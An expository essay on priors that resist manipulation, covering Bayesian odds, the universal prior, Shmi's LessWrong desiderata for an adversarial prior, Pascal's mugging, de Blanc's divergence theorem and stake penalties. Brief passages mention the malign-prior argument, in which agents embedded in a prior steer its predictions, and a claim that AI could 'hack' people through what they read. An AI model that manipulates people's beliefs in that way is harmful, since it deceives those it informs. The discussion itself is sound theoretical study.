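# Priors that resist manipulation: what they must satisfy and what they cost in learning

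## Priors, evidence and the ways an opponent can use them

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to hypotheses before the evidence under discussion arrives. In the Bayesian account of learning, the agent revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, then acts on the result. The rule does not determine the prior. According to *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), the established view among Bayesians is that rationality requires coherent probabilities and proper updating but puts no further constraint on the prior. Every prior therefore amounts to an assumption about the world, which serves an agent well in some circumstances and badly in others.

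Priors are usually judged by how fast an agent can learn with them when nobody is trying to exploit its mistakes. But some people, such as swindlers, bookmakers and blackmailers, stand to gain from those mistakes. If they know the agent's prior, or can guess it, they can use it to choose which claims, bets, evidence or threats the agent meets. A prior resists manipulation to the extent that knowing it does not help them exploit the agent.

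### Odds and bits of evidence

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance of winning. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the number of times more probable that evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, connects the two:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

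The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) works through an example from mortality statistics. An American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000 had a 0.87 percent chance of dying during the year, or odds of about 1 to 114. About 57 percent of the people who died that year were at least 75, against 5.6 percent of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Learning that the person was at least 75 therefore raises the odds to about 1 to 11, a probability of 8.2 percent.

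Evidence can be conveniently measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 and n bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power n. The bits from independent pieces of evidence add up. If a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, about ten bits bring it level with its negation, since ten bits multiply the odds by 1,024, and about ten more bring it to 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives the example of a belief with log odds of minus 30 bits, which 5 bits of support raise only to minus 25, so the agent should still disbelieve it. If an agent assigns a hypothesis probability zero, its log odds are minus infinity, and no finite amount of evidence can raise its probability above zero.

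### Expected utility

Probabilities turn into actions by way of expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome (its utility) by the probability of that outcome given the act, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4. So the walker takes the umbrella. (With infinitely many outcomes the sum can fail to converge at all, and claims of unlimited size bring that about.)

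The umbrella calculation assumes that the weather does not depend on whether the agent takes an umbrella. The same entry treats the states of the world as outside the agent's control. It notes that the main rival definitions of expected utility agree when the agent's act carries no information about which state is the actual one, provided a more technical condition on how acts and states together fix the outcomes also holds. The entry's exception is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has filled a box or left it empty based on a forecast of what the agent will do. An opponent who forecasts the agent's reactions can likewise make the agent's act informative about the state.

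### The universal prior

Since so much depends on the starting point, it is natural to look for one that would do for any problem. The best-known candidate is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible source of data as a computer program and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Write the data as a string x of zeros and ones, and fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The prior weight of x is then

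$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output starts with x, leaving out those that merely add unread digits to a program already counted. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the intuition behind the formula: M(x) is the chance that the machine's output starts with x when fair coin flips supply its input.

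Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea with two Python programs. One prints zeros forever. The other prints ten zeros and then ones forever, and it is longer because it needs a counter. If their lengths were, hypothetically, 100 and 120 bits, their weights would be 2^-100 and 2^-120, making the first program's weight about a million (2^20) times greater. After ten zeros both programs fit the data perfectly, so if we consider only these two, the prior alone makes an eleventh zero about a million times more probable than a one. If a one does appear, the first program is permanently ruled out.

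Neth does not claim that these are the shortest programs for the job, and there is a reason for the caution. The universal prior is uncomputable. Finding the shortest program that prints a given string would require knowing, for every shorter program that is still running, whether it will ever print that string, and no general procedure can settle this. A computer can approximate the prior, for instance by giving up the search after a fixed time. (The weights also depend on the choice of programming language.)

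### Indifferent nature and an interested opponent

An agent that predicts with the universal prior will converge on the true probabilities if some computable process, even a random one, generates the data. Sterkenburg states this result for any weighted mixture of hypotheses that includes the true one, with the qualification that convergence happens "with probability 1". There may still be sequences on which the predictions never settle down, but the true process has zero probability of producing one. This is as good as certainty when the data are generated without regard to the agent, but an opponent can deliberately search for the exceptional sequences.

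Neth credits the philosopher Hilary Putnam with a standard recipe for constructing a sequence that a given computable predictor can't learn to predict. At each step, the opponent calculates the probability the predictor gives to the next digit being a one. If that probability is below one half, the opponent makes the digit a one; otherwise, the opponent makes it a zero. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, yet the predictor never does better on it than random guessing, however long it runs. No ordinary computer could carry out this attack against the universal prior, because that prior's predictions can't be computed. But any predictor that an agent can really use is computable, and so open to the attack.

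A medical example from Arbital shows the same weakness. In a population of blood donors, about 1 in 100,000 has HIV. The screening test is positive for 99.7 percent of infected people and 0.2 percent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 500. A donor who tests positive therefore has odds of about 1 to 200 of being infected, and should not panic. According to Arbital, this applies to people screened at random, and someone who was tested because of a specific worry has a different prior. Suppose the person reporting the result wants the donor to panic. If the test's errors are independent, a healthy donor's blood will give a false positive about once in every 500 runs. A tester who repeats the test until it is positive, and then shows only that result, can produce a positive for anyone. The reported result looks the same as one from a single test, but its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of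 about 500.

None of this necessarily counts against the prior itself. In the discussion under *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a post on telling adversarial encounters from indifferent ones, a commenter points out that the universal prior already covers many worlds with adversaries, so an agent with unlimited computing power could use it unchanged against an opponent. This seems right for cases like the dishonest tester, since an agent that gives fair weight to the hypothesis "this person is showing me only the positives" will not be fooled. But the argument doesn't help an agent with limited computing power, which has to leave out most hypotheses and cannot be sure it has kept the one that describes its opponent's strategy.

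### Where an opponent can act

An opponent can manipulate an agent by promising it something of enormous value. Expected utility is probability multiplied by value, and the opponent can make the promised value as large as he likes by adding a few words. If the agent's probabilities do not fall as fast as the promised values grow, some promise will be large enough to change what the agent does.

An opponent can also exploit an agent's prior through the terms of a bet. Suppose an agent believes a coin is fair, but an opponent knows that it lands heads three times in four. The opponent offers a bet in which the agent wins 11 units if the coin lands tails and loses 10 if it lands heads. The agent calculates an expected gain of half a unit (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10), but the true expected value is −4.75. Neth recalls a result going back to Bruno de Finetti that an agent whose probabilities are incoherent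 will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The agent in this example has broken no rule of probability, but the coherence that protects it against a guaranteed loss does not protect it against a better-informed opponent.

An opponent can also mislead the agent by selecting which evidence it sees, as when a tester discards negative results. Every item can be genuine, but the agent usually can't see the rule the opponent used to pick them.

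An opponent may also control how the environment responds to the agent's actions. A burglar who watches which door the householder guards will use the other one, so records of past break-ins are a poor guide to the next. This makes prediction harder, and learning too, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. They find that AIXI does not explore enough and can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely, which an opponent who knows of the bias can rely on.

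An opponent can also attack the hypotheses themselves, for example by tampering with the programming language in which the agent measures simplicity. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior, just by choosing a perverse language, under which an agent with a finite lifetime regards every possible course of action as equally good. Some programs in the universal prior might also contain agents that try to influence its predictions. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* begins by questioning whether this would be an attack, because if the prior is right to take such agents seriously, perhaps everyone else should too.

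Finally, an opponent can make threats, which are unusual in that they need not involve lying. "Pay me or I will break your window" can be true. The agent's problem is that the threat is worth making because the agent is ready to believe it and respond sensibly.

### Exploitation and deception

The example of the window shows that an agent might want protection from both exploitation and deception. Exploitation means making an agent act to its own loss, while deception means making it believe something false, whether or not it loses by acting on the belief. A householder who pays the man with the brick loses money without having believed anything untrue. Someone who believes a false story about a distant island, and never has occasion to act on it, is deceived but loses nothing.

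A single adjustment to the prior often makes one of these two problems worse. Suppose a family gives even odds to the hypothesis that its well is contaminated. A filter costs 100, and drinking contaminated water would do harm worth 150. A positive result from a test with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 raises the odds to 4 to 1. The expected harm is then 0.8 × 150 = 120, so the family buys the filter. A dishonest filter salesman can exploit this by forging a positive result. To stop him, the family lowers its prior odds on contamination to 1 to 1,000. A positive result now raises the odds only to 1 to 250, the expected harm is less than 1, and the family doesn't buy the filter.

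A factory upstream, however, has polluted the well and wants the neighbours to think the water is clean. Under the old prior, an honest positive test left the family at 4 to 1 for contamination, so the factory would have needed more than two bits of misleading evidence to make them think the water was probably clean. The new prior protects the family against the other opponent, but it leaves them at 250 to 1 for clean water even after an honest positive test, so the factory doesn't need to mislead them at all.

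Guarding against deception can also leave an agent vulnerable to threats. An agent that is careful to believe only what the evidence supports is hard to deceive, but it will believe a credible threat as soon as it hears one, which makes it a good target for further threats.

Part of the difficulty is that the family changed its beliefs to fix a problem with its purchases. It could have left its odds alone and made it a rule never to buy from the person who ran the test. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* similarly separates, in the case of enormous promises, a flaw in what the agent believes from the problem of how to act on tiny chances of huge payoffs. A rule about actions doesn't involve the prior and leaves beliefs accurate, but the family will now also turn away honest salesmen who run their own tests.

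### The price in bits

What the family gave up is easy to calculate. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so if an agent divides its prior odds on a hypothesis by k, the evidence has to be k times stronger to bring it to the same conclusion. In bits, the extra evidence is

$$\log_2 k$$

For improbable hypotheses, odds and probability are nearly equal, so the formula also holds for their prior probabilities. The family divided its odds by 1,000, a reduction of about ten bits. Each independent positive test adds two bits, so the family needs five more to make up the difference. They would now buy the filter after six honest positive results instead of one.

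Sterkenburg proves a bound that leads to the same figure by a different argument. A learner's log loss at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a digit predicted with probability one half adds one bit. Its regret against a hypothesis is its total loss minus that of someone who believed the hypothesis from the start. If the learner predicts with a weighted mixture of hypotheses, its regret against any one of them is at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. Dividing the weight by k therefore raises the bound by log₂ k bits.

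Unlike the guarantee about convergence, this one holds for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent picked. It does not contradict Putnam's recipe, because the computable predictor always leaves out the hypothesis that describes the recipe's output. The bound limits how badly the agent predicts, but not how much money it loses. An agent can predict rather well and still lose a fortune on a single high-stakes bet.

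The evidence needed to offset a cut in a hypothesis's prior weight grows only with the logarithm of the cut, so even drastic caution can seem to slow learning very little. Dividing the weight by a million takes about 20 extra bits of evidence to offset, and dividing it by 10 to the power 100 takes about 332. An agent that receives a few bits of honest evidence every minute would gather 332 bits in a few hours, but an agent that gets only one warning of a flood may never receive even 20. If all the evidence comes from the opponent, who can manufacture as much as he likes, counting bits is of little use until the agent has worked out how much evidence each of his reports provides.

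## Three proposed conditions for an adversarial prior

On 9 November 2022, Shmi, a member of the discussion forum LessWrong, posted *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, a short list of properties that a manipulation-resistant prior would probably have. Shmi writes that they are not an expert, are not confident in the idea, and had found no earlier discussion of it online. The post contains no mathematics, but it is useful because it turns the common feeling that some offers are too good to be true into explicit requirements that others can test.

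Shmi was thinking about Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for a small sum and promises an enormous reward. The offer might be honest, like a lottery ticket, or it might be an advance-fee fraud of the "Nigerian prince" kind. LessWrong's index of posts on the puzzle, *Pascal’s Mugging*, lists dozens of attempts going back to 2007. According to Shmi, most of the discussion is about ignoring tiny probabilities and putting up with the occasional loss, as when people walk past a ten-dollar note on a busy pavement because somebody would have taken a real one. Shmi wanted to begin with a general method for telling adversarial encounters from indifferent ones, and only then apply it to the mugger. Whatever the method turned out to be, it would probably have these properties:

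1. When there is no adversary, the prior reduces to the universal prior.
2. The agent severely penalises an attack by a less intelligent adversary, and does so more harshly the wider the gap in intelligence.
3. The agent cannot tell an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary from the non-adversarial case.

A stupid mugger would then leave empty-handed, a brilliant one would get the money without the victim noticing, and others would fall somewhere in between. Shmi suspects that the list is incomplete. The list also mixes goals with limits, since nobody would want to miss manipulation by a brilliant attacker.

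### A telltale sign

An agent needs little special machinery to punish stupid adversaries, because ordinary updating already accomplishes most of this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent receives a letter offering a deal and gives even odds that the writer is honest or a crude swindler. Crude swindlers ask for payment in gift cards 90 percent of the time, and honest writers do so 1 percent of the time. If the letter asks for gift cards, that request provides about six and a half bits of evidence against honesty, and the odds that the writer is honest fall to 1 to 90, a probability of about 1.1 percent.

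A perfect imitator asks for gift cards exactly as rarely as honest people do. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever the letter contains, and the agent stays at 50 percent. For less perfect imitators the result lies in between, provided that the agent knows how often they slip:

| How often hostile writers show the sign | Chance of honesty if the sign appears | Chance of honesty if it does not |
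|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 30% | 3.2% | 59% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 52% |
| 1% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle column, the penalty shrinks as the adversary gets better at hiding, and it vanishes when the imitation is perfect. Both the graded penalty and the lack of any penalty for a perfect imitator follow from Bayes' rule, so nobody has to build them into the prior.

The agent does need the right hypotheses about its attackers, though. If it believes that all swindlers are crude, a letter without gift cards raises the chance of honesty from 50 to 91 percent. A perfect imitator sends such a letter 99 times in 100, so the agent then trusts him more than it did before he wrote. If it instead assumes that half of all hostile writers are perfect imitators, the same letter raises the chance only to 64 percent. The agent then gets about one bit less evidence against crude swindlers, because gift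 cards have a likelihood ratio of about 45 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. That loss seems acceptable given the added protection against imitators.

### What "intelligence" would measure

The penalty in this example depends on how much more often hostile writers show the sign than honest ones do. It doesn't measure intelligence, since a clever person can be bad at hiding the sign. An opponent also doesn't need to be clever to win. Someone who offers an unfavourable bet on a biased coin only has to know one fact about the coin that the agent does not.

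One way to make the word precise is to count how many layers deep a player models the other players. A player with no depth treats the others as part of the environment. A player one level up models an opponent who does that, a player two levels up models an opponent who models opponents, and so on. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses this measure, called depth of mentalising, to study deception in repeated games. Players who reason more deeply can manipulate shallower players by influencing what they come to believe. In one kind of game, a player makes an offer, and if the other player rejects it, both get nothing.

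A shallow player can't reconstruct a deeper player's plan, but it may still notice that the offers are unlike anything it expected. Under the paper's proposal, the shallow player keeps comparing what it sees with what its model predicts, and switches to a strategy meant for an unknown opponent when the two stop matching. This reduced the deeper players' advantage and deterred manipulation in simulations of a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and of a game with partly shared interests.

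So a gap in intelligence, at least on this measure, does not by itself make an attack undetectable. But *ℵ-IPOMDP* acknowledges that the defence, walking away from a suspicious game, is itself a pattern that a deep enough opponent can learn to exploit. An opponent who knows how far the offers can drift before the other player walks away will keep them just inside that limit.

It is also risky to infer from a crude attack that the attacker is stupid. Cormac Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argues that the swindler faces a classification problem. Every target who replies takes work, and a target who replies but never pays is a false positive. When few people can be swindled, false positives can wipe out the profit. An absurd letter helps the swindler because sensible people ignore it, so most of those who reply are credulous.

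The effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people would answer a plausible letter, 100 of them would eventually pay 2,000 each, and each reply costs the swindler 25 in time. He takes in 200,000 and spends 250,000, a loss of 50,000 that puts him out of business. Now suppose an absurd letter puts off 99 percent of the people who would never have paid and 30 percent of those who would have. He handles 169 replies at a cost of 4,225 and takes in 140,000, a profit of 135,775.

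An agent is still right to discard the absurd letter, because its absurdity is equally strong evidence of hostility whether the writer slipped or planned it. The agent would be wrong to conclude that the writer is stupid and then relax its guard against his next move. Shmi's penalty therefore works better if it depends on the likelihood ratio of what the agent observes than if it depends on an estimate of the opponent's mind.

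### Attackers who leave no trace

Shmi infers that a really clever mugger will get the money, but being undetectable is not enough. Suppose the letter asks for 10 and promises 15. If the writer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the deal is worth 0.5 × 15 − 10 = −2.5, so the agent refuses. The mugger succeeds only if the agent believes that attackers are rare. If it believes nine writers in ten are honest, the deal is worth 3.5 and the agent pays.

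Undetectability guarantees that the agent will treat the imitator and the honest writer alike, and if attackers are common it will refuse both. Out of 100 letters, half of them honest, refusing everything saves the agent 500 that it would have lost to swindlers and forgoes 250 that it would have gained from honest writers. The honest writers also lose a customer through no fault of their own.

The agent would accept this deal if the probability of honesty were above two thirds, or odds of 2 to 1. It starts at odds of 1 to 1, so it needs one more bit of evidence. But if the imitation is perfect, further letters also have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them would change the odds. The missing bit has to come from a source the imitator does not control, such as a bank reference that honest writers can produce twice as often as swindlers can.

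In a later comment about how AI might cause human extinction, Shmi describes a more troubling kind of undetectable attack. Shmi writes that people are easy to "hack" through what they read and hear, and that "being hacked does not feel like it." It feels like changing one's mind for good reasons, and the victim will argue that this is what happened. If that is right, introspection has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The victim's friends may detect it more reliably, because Shmi says such influence doesn't work on everyone, and friends it didn't affect can compare the victim's new opinions with the old ones.

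Most swindlers also can't imitate honest people indefinitely. One who behaved honestly in every respect, including sending the 15, would do no harm. To profit, he has to break the pattern at some point, and an agent that has risked only 10 by then loses only 10. But a swindler can keep his word over small sums and wait for a large one. The exceptions are frauds that the victim never discovers, such as a worthless insurance policy on a house that doesn't burn down.

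### When nobody is attacking

It sounds harmless to require that the prior reduce to the universal prior when there is no adversary. But an agent that could apply the requirement directly would already have to know that it was not under attack, and in that case it would not need an adversarial prior. If it does not know, it has to give some probability h to being in hostile company. Write U for the universal prior and A for the probabilities that the agent would assign if it were sure of an adversary. Its actual prior for a string of observations x is then

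$$P(x) = (1-h)\,U(x) + h\,A(x)$$

This equals U only if h is zero or the two sets of predictions agree. But U has weight 1 − h in the mixture, so by Sterkenburg's regret bound the agent's total log loss exceeds that of someone using the universal prior by at most

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{1-h}$$

bits, however long the data run. An agent that gives even odds to hostility pays at most one bit, and one that is 99 percent sure of hostility pays at most 6.6. In this weaker sense an agent can meet Shmi's requirement without knowing whether it is under attack, and suspicion turns out to be cheap.

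However, suspicion also changes what the agent does. An honest writer and a perfect imitator behave identically until the money is due, so the agent can only tell them apart after it has paid. If it refuses every deal when it thinks honesty and deception are equally likely, it never sees anyone keep a promise, and its estimate never changes. It would learn more by occasionally risking a small amount, provided that swindlers don't recognise the test and act honestly during it.

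Much therefore depends on h, and it is hard to say where an agent should get it. In the LessWrong discussion *does solomonoff always win*, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that the universal prior's guarantees about beliefs should generally carry over to decisions as long as the environment is not "devilish". He asks whether those who doubt this are assuming an adversary more intelligent than the agent. Another participant finds this convincing but incomplete, because calling devilish environments rare requires a prior over all mathematically possible universes, including uncomputable ones, and the participant knows of no such prior.

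That objection seems right about formal justification. In practice, people estimate h from records, such as by counting how many unsolicited offers turned out to be frauds. Such a count is useful, but swindlers can react to it. If past honesty makes everybody trusting, fraud becomes more profitable, and the next hundred offers will include more frauds than the last hundred.

### Does the universal prior already cover adversaries?

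One of the post's two replies makes the argument, already mentioned, that the universal prior covers worlds with adversaries and so needs no adversarial version. The commenter thinks the prior's real fault is that nobody can compute it, which makes it equally useless with or without adversaries.

The gift-card example supports part of this, since its penalties came from ordinary updating over hypotheses that included a swindler. The argument also reveals a confusion in Shmi's list. If the universal prior already contains adversaries, it is the wrong prior for an agent that knows it has no adversaries. That agent should remove the hostile hypotheses and redistribute their weight among the rest.

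However, the claim that the prior covers all adversaries is too strong, because its hypotheses are computer programs and cover only opponents that a program can simulate. To use the universal prior, an agent would need a hypercomputer, an imaginary machine that can compute what no ordinary computer can, and the prior's hypotheses would not include an opponent with a similar machine. The commenter concedes in a footnote that the agent would also have to know that nothing else in its universe has a comparably powerful hypercomputer, an assumption that seems impossible to justify.

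Game theorists call the general version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. Each player needs beliefs that give some probability to what the other will actually do, but what the other will do depends on that player's beliefs about the first, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this with a class of strategies broad enough to contain the players' best responses to their beliefs about one another. In a repeated game whose rules they know, such players come to behave almost as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. If they don't know the rules, they can still reach this result with a variant in which each player occasionally draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were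 true.

This repairs the gap in principle but gives an agent little protection in practice. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but without any signal that it has done so. An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for a player. It means only that each player is responding about as well as it can to what the other is doing, which may be true of someone handing over a wallet at gunpoint.

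Uncomputability seems to hurt an agent more against adversaries than among strangers met at random, contrary to the commenter's other claim that it hurts equally in both cases. Suppose an agent's list of hypotheses omits the strategies that 1 percent of strangers follow. If it meets strangers at random, it will be unprepared for about one encounter in a hundred. An opponent who knows the list can pick an omitted strategy every time, so the same gap does a hundred times more damage. So Shmi was right to look for something extra for hostile encounters, but the need for it comes from the agent's limited computing power.

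The commenter adds that agents with limited computing power must rely on rough heuristics and social structures. Society punishes anyone who demands money by claiming to have a device that will kill many people. The punishment is very harsh if the threat is credible and still fairly harsh if it is not. This policy works even if nobody judges the claim correctly. It makes attacks less worthwhile for the attacker, which lowers h for everyone, including agents who could never have spotted the attack themselves.

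The other reply, a single sentence, proposes a prior for bets of expected value X that shrinks in proportion to 1/X. The agent's suspicion would then depend on the size of the offer, not on any judgement of the person making it. By contrast, an agent that gives a stranger a fixed 1 percent chance of being honest will refuse to hand over 10 for a promised 15, but it should accept if he promises more than 1,000.

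## Pascal's mugging: claims of unlimited size

If an agent gives every stranger the same small chance of being honest, a swindler can win it over by promising more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* gave an extreme example and named the puzzle. A stranger asks for five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, the result is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger.

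The stranger is almost certainly lying, but that hardly changes the decision of an agent that multiplies probability by value. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by this probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced the threat with a promise in a 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with 100. Pascal refuses, putting the chance that the man keeps his word at perhaps one in 1,000. The mugger then raises his offer to 20,000 livres, which at those odds has an expected value of 20 livres, twice what the wallet holds. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is far less likely to return with 20,000 livres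 than with 100.

The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them, and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, at one in 10 quadrillion. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one.

Pascal's trouble starts when he puts a single probability on promises of every size. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Pascal had earlier lowered his estimate as the promise grew, and that the mugger raised no objection. If Pascal had gone on doing this he would have kept his money. (An agent that commits itself to ignoring blackmail has an answer to Yudkowsky's stranger, according to *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, but not to Bostrom's, who is offering a trade.)

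### Why a complexity penalty is not enough

The universal prior gives a hypothesis less weight the more bits its description takes, so a story about magic powers starts out very improbable. But a few extra bits can specify a vastly larger number. Suppose a mugger's story has probability p when he promises to save 9 lives, and each further "to the power of 9" adds 10 bits to the description, which divides the probability by 1,024. The expected number of lives saved is 9p for the first promise and about 378,000p for a promise of 9^9 lives, or about 387 million. The next promise, 9^(9^9) lives, is a number with 369,693,100 digits, and the 20-bit penalty removes about six of them.

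In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky accepts that a complexity penalty might deal with a promise to save a googol lives (10^100). A full description of the story would have to include the physics of the mugger's home universe and the workings of his mind. If that takes more than 332 bits, the probability is below 10^-100 and the promise is worth less than one life. The same defence fails against a promise to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol). It would need a description more than a googol bits long, but a short program can compute a googolplex, so the real description is far shorter. Bostrom's mugger promises only 10^18 days, which is too few to create this problem. Yudkowsky says he would put the chance that a random person has such powers below 1 in 10^18, which makes the promised days worth less than the one day given up in exchange.

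Yudkowsky rejects the common reply that the possibilities cancel out because paying might just as easily kill a googolplex people as save them. He argues that nothing makes them cancel exactly. Suppose both chances are about 10^-50 and they differ by one part in a trillion. The difference is 10^-62, and a googolplex multiplied by 10^-62 is still roughly a googolplex. What the mugger says is likely to make the two chances differ by at least that much.

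In his original post, Yudkowsky also considers penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would stop the mugger, because simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes enormous amounts of both. But it would also favour the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating the backdrop takes much less computation than simulating real galaxies.

### De Blanc's theorem

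The problem does not need a mugger. An agent with the universal prior already has every mugger's story among its hypotheses, whether or not anybody tells it one. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that for such an agent the expected utility sums have no answer. He treats the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers (what the agent does) to whole numbers (what it gets back). The agent has tried a few inputs and is considering a new one. The proof rests on three assumptions:

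1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations so far.
2. These probabilities have a computable floor. Given the code for an environment, a program can calculate a positive number that is no greater than that environment's probability.
3. Utility has no limit. More exactly, its absolute value is always at least as large as some computable function that is itself unbounded.

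The proof works because some short programs have enormous outputs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs gives on the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n. De Blanc uses the program that produced B(n) to build an environment that agrees with all the agent's observations, but in which the new input leads to something with a utility of at least B(n) in absolute value. By the second assumption, this environment has a probability of at least 1/q(n) for some computable function q. B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often, so infinitely many environments contribute a term of size 1 or more, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

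The agent therefore can't determine whether paying the mugger is better than refusing, or whether tea is better than coffee. A computable utility function avoids this problem only if it is bounded.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and listed some ways to avoid it. One is to drop the assumption that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. He likens that assumption to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can compute. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest choice. An agent that keeps unlimited utility and still considers every computable environment has to give up the second assumption and let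 its probabilities fall faster.

### A limit on what a promise can be worth

Suppose the agent's probability for any claim worth X is at most c/X, where c is a constant. Then the expected value of the claim is at most

$$\frac{c}{X}\times X = c$$

and the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Suppose a mugger asks for 10 and the agent, instead of giving every stranger a 1 percent chance of honesty, applies a stake penalty with c = 5. A promise of 1,000 then has a probability of at most 0.5 percent and a promise of a million at most 0.0005 percent. Both are worth at most 5, so the agent keeps its 10.

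One commenter made this 1/X proposal in reply to Shmi, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* likewise proposes a linear prior to bound the agent's losses. The probability must fall at least as fast as 1/X. If it fell as 1/√X, a promise of X would have an expected value of √X, and the mugger could get 10 out of the agent by promising slightly more than 100.

However, the limit applies to each claim separately, and *Pascal's Muggle* shows why that is a problem. Suppose the agent gives exactly a 1/N chance that a mugger will save N lives for five dollars. Paying would then save one life in expectation, which is a very low price for a life. The agent could even offer a penny for N/500 lives instead. This smaller promise is 500 times more probable, so the penny would also save one life in expectation.

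The total over all claims is also infinite, because claims of N lives, N + 1, N + 2 and so on would each add one expected life. A strict 1/X rule for every whole number isn't a possible prior, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while probabilities must add up to 1. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* concludes from this that the prior has to fall faster than 1/X. But even with 1/X², where the probabilities have a finite sum, the expected value is infinite, because each claim contributes X × 1/X² = 1/X and the sum of those contributions grows without limit.

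Yudkowsky's solution is to apply the complexity penalty as well. A claim with stakes X and a description ℓ bits long then gets a prior in proportion to

$$\frac{2^{-\ell}}{X}$$

Multiplying by X leaves 2^-ℓ, and the universal prior counts programs so that these terms sum to at most 1. The total expected value is therefore finite too, however many claims there are.

This prior breaks de Blanc's second assumption. Short programs can describe stakes that outgrow every computable function of the programs' length, so once the agent divides probabilities by those stakes, no program can compute a minimum probability from the description alone. This makes learning harder. Under the universal prior, about n bits of evidence make up for an n-bit description, but with a stake penalty, no computable function of n bounds the evidence an n-bit hypothesis might need.

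### Hanson's reason for the limit

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, which Wikipedia's article *Pascal’s Mugging* dates to 21 October 2007, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to believe in the stake penalty other than that it fixes the arithmetic. On an island of 1,000 people where one person holds the only key to the dam, a random islander has one chance in 1,000 of being the keyholder. Similarly, if someone can decide the fate of a googolplex people, almost everyone in that universe must be someone whose fate that person can decide. An agent with no evidence about which person it is should therefore think it very unlikely that it is the decider.

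Yudkowsky's version allows for shared responsibility. Suppose that up to 10 people can count as deciding an event, and up to 10 events can settle a person's fate. Each person then has at most 100 deciders, so a universe of Y people has at most 100Y pairs of a person and one of their deciders. Someone who decides the fate of X people is the decider in X of these pairs, so at most 100Y/X people can be in that position. A random person's chance of being one of them is at most 100/X. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty because it penalizes the agent's improbable position, not the size of the universe.

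Bostrom's mugger promises all those happy days to Pascal himself, so counting days might help where counting people doesn't. If Pascal will live for 10^18 days, only one of them is the day in the alley that determines whether he gets the others, and it would be a remarkable coincidence for today to be that day.

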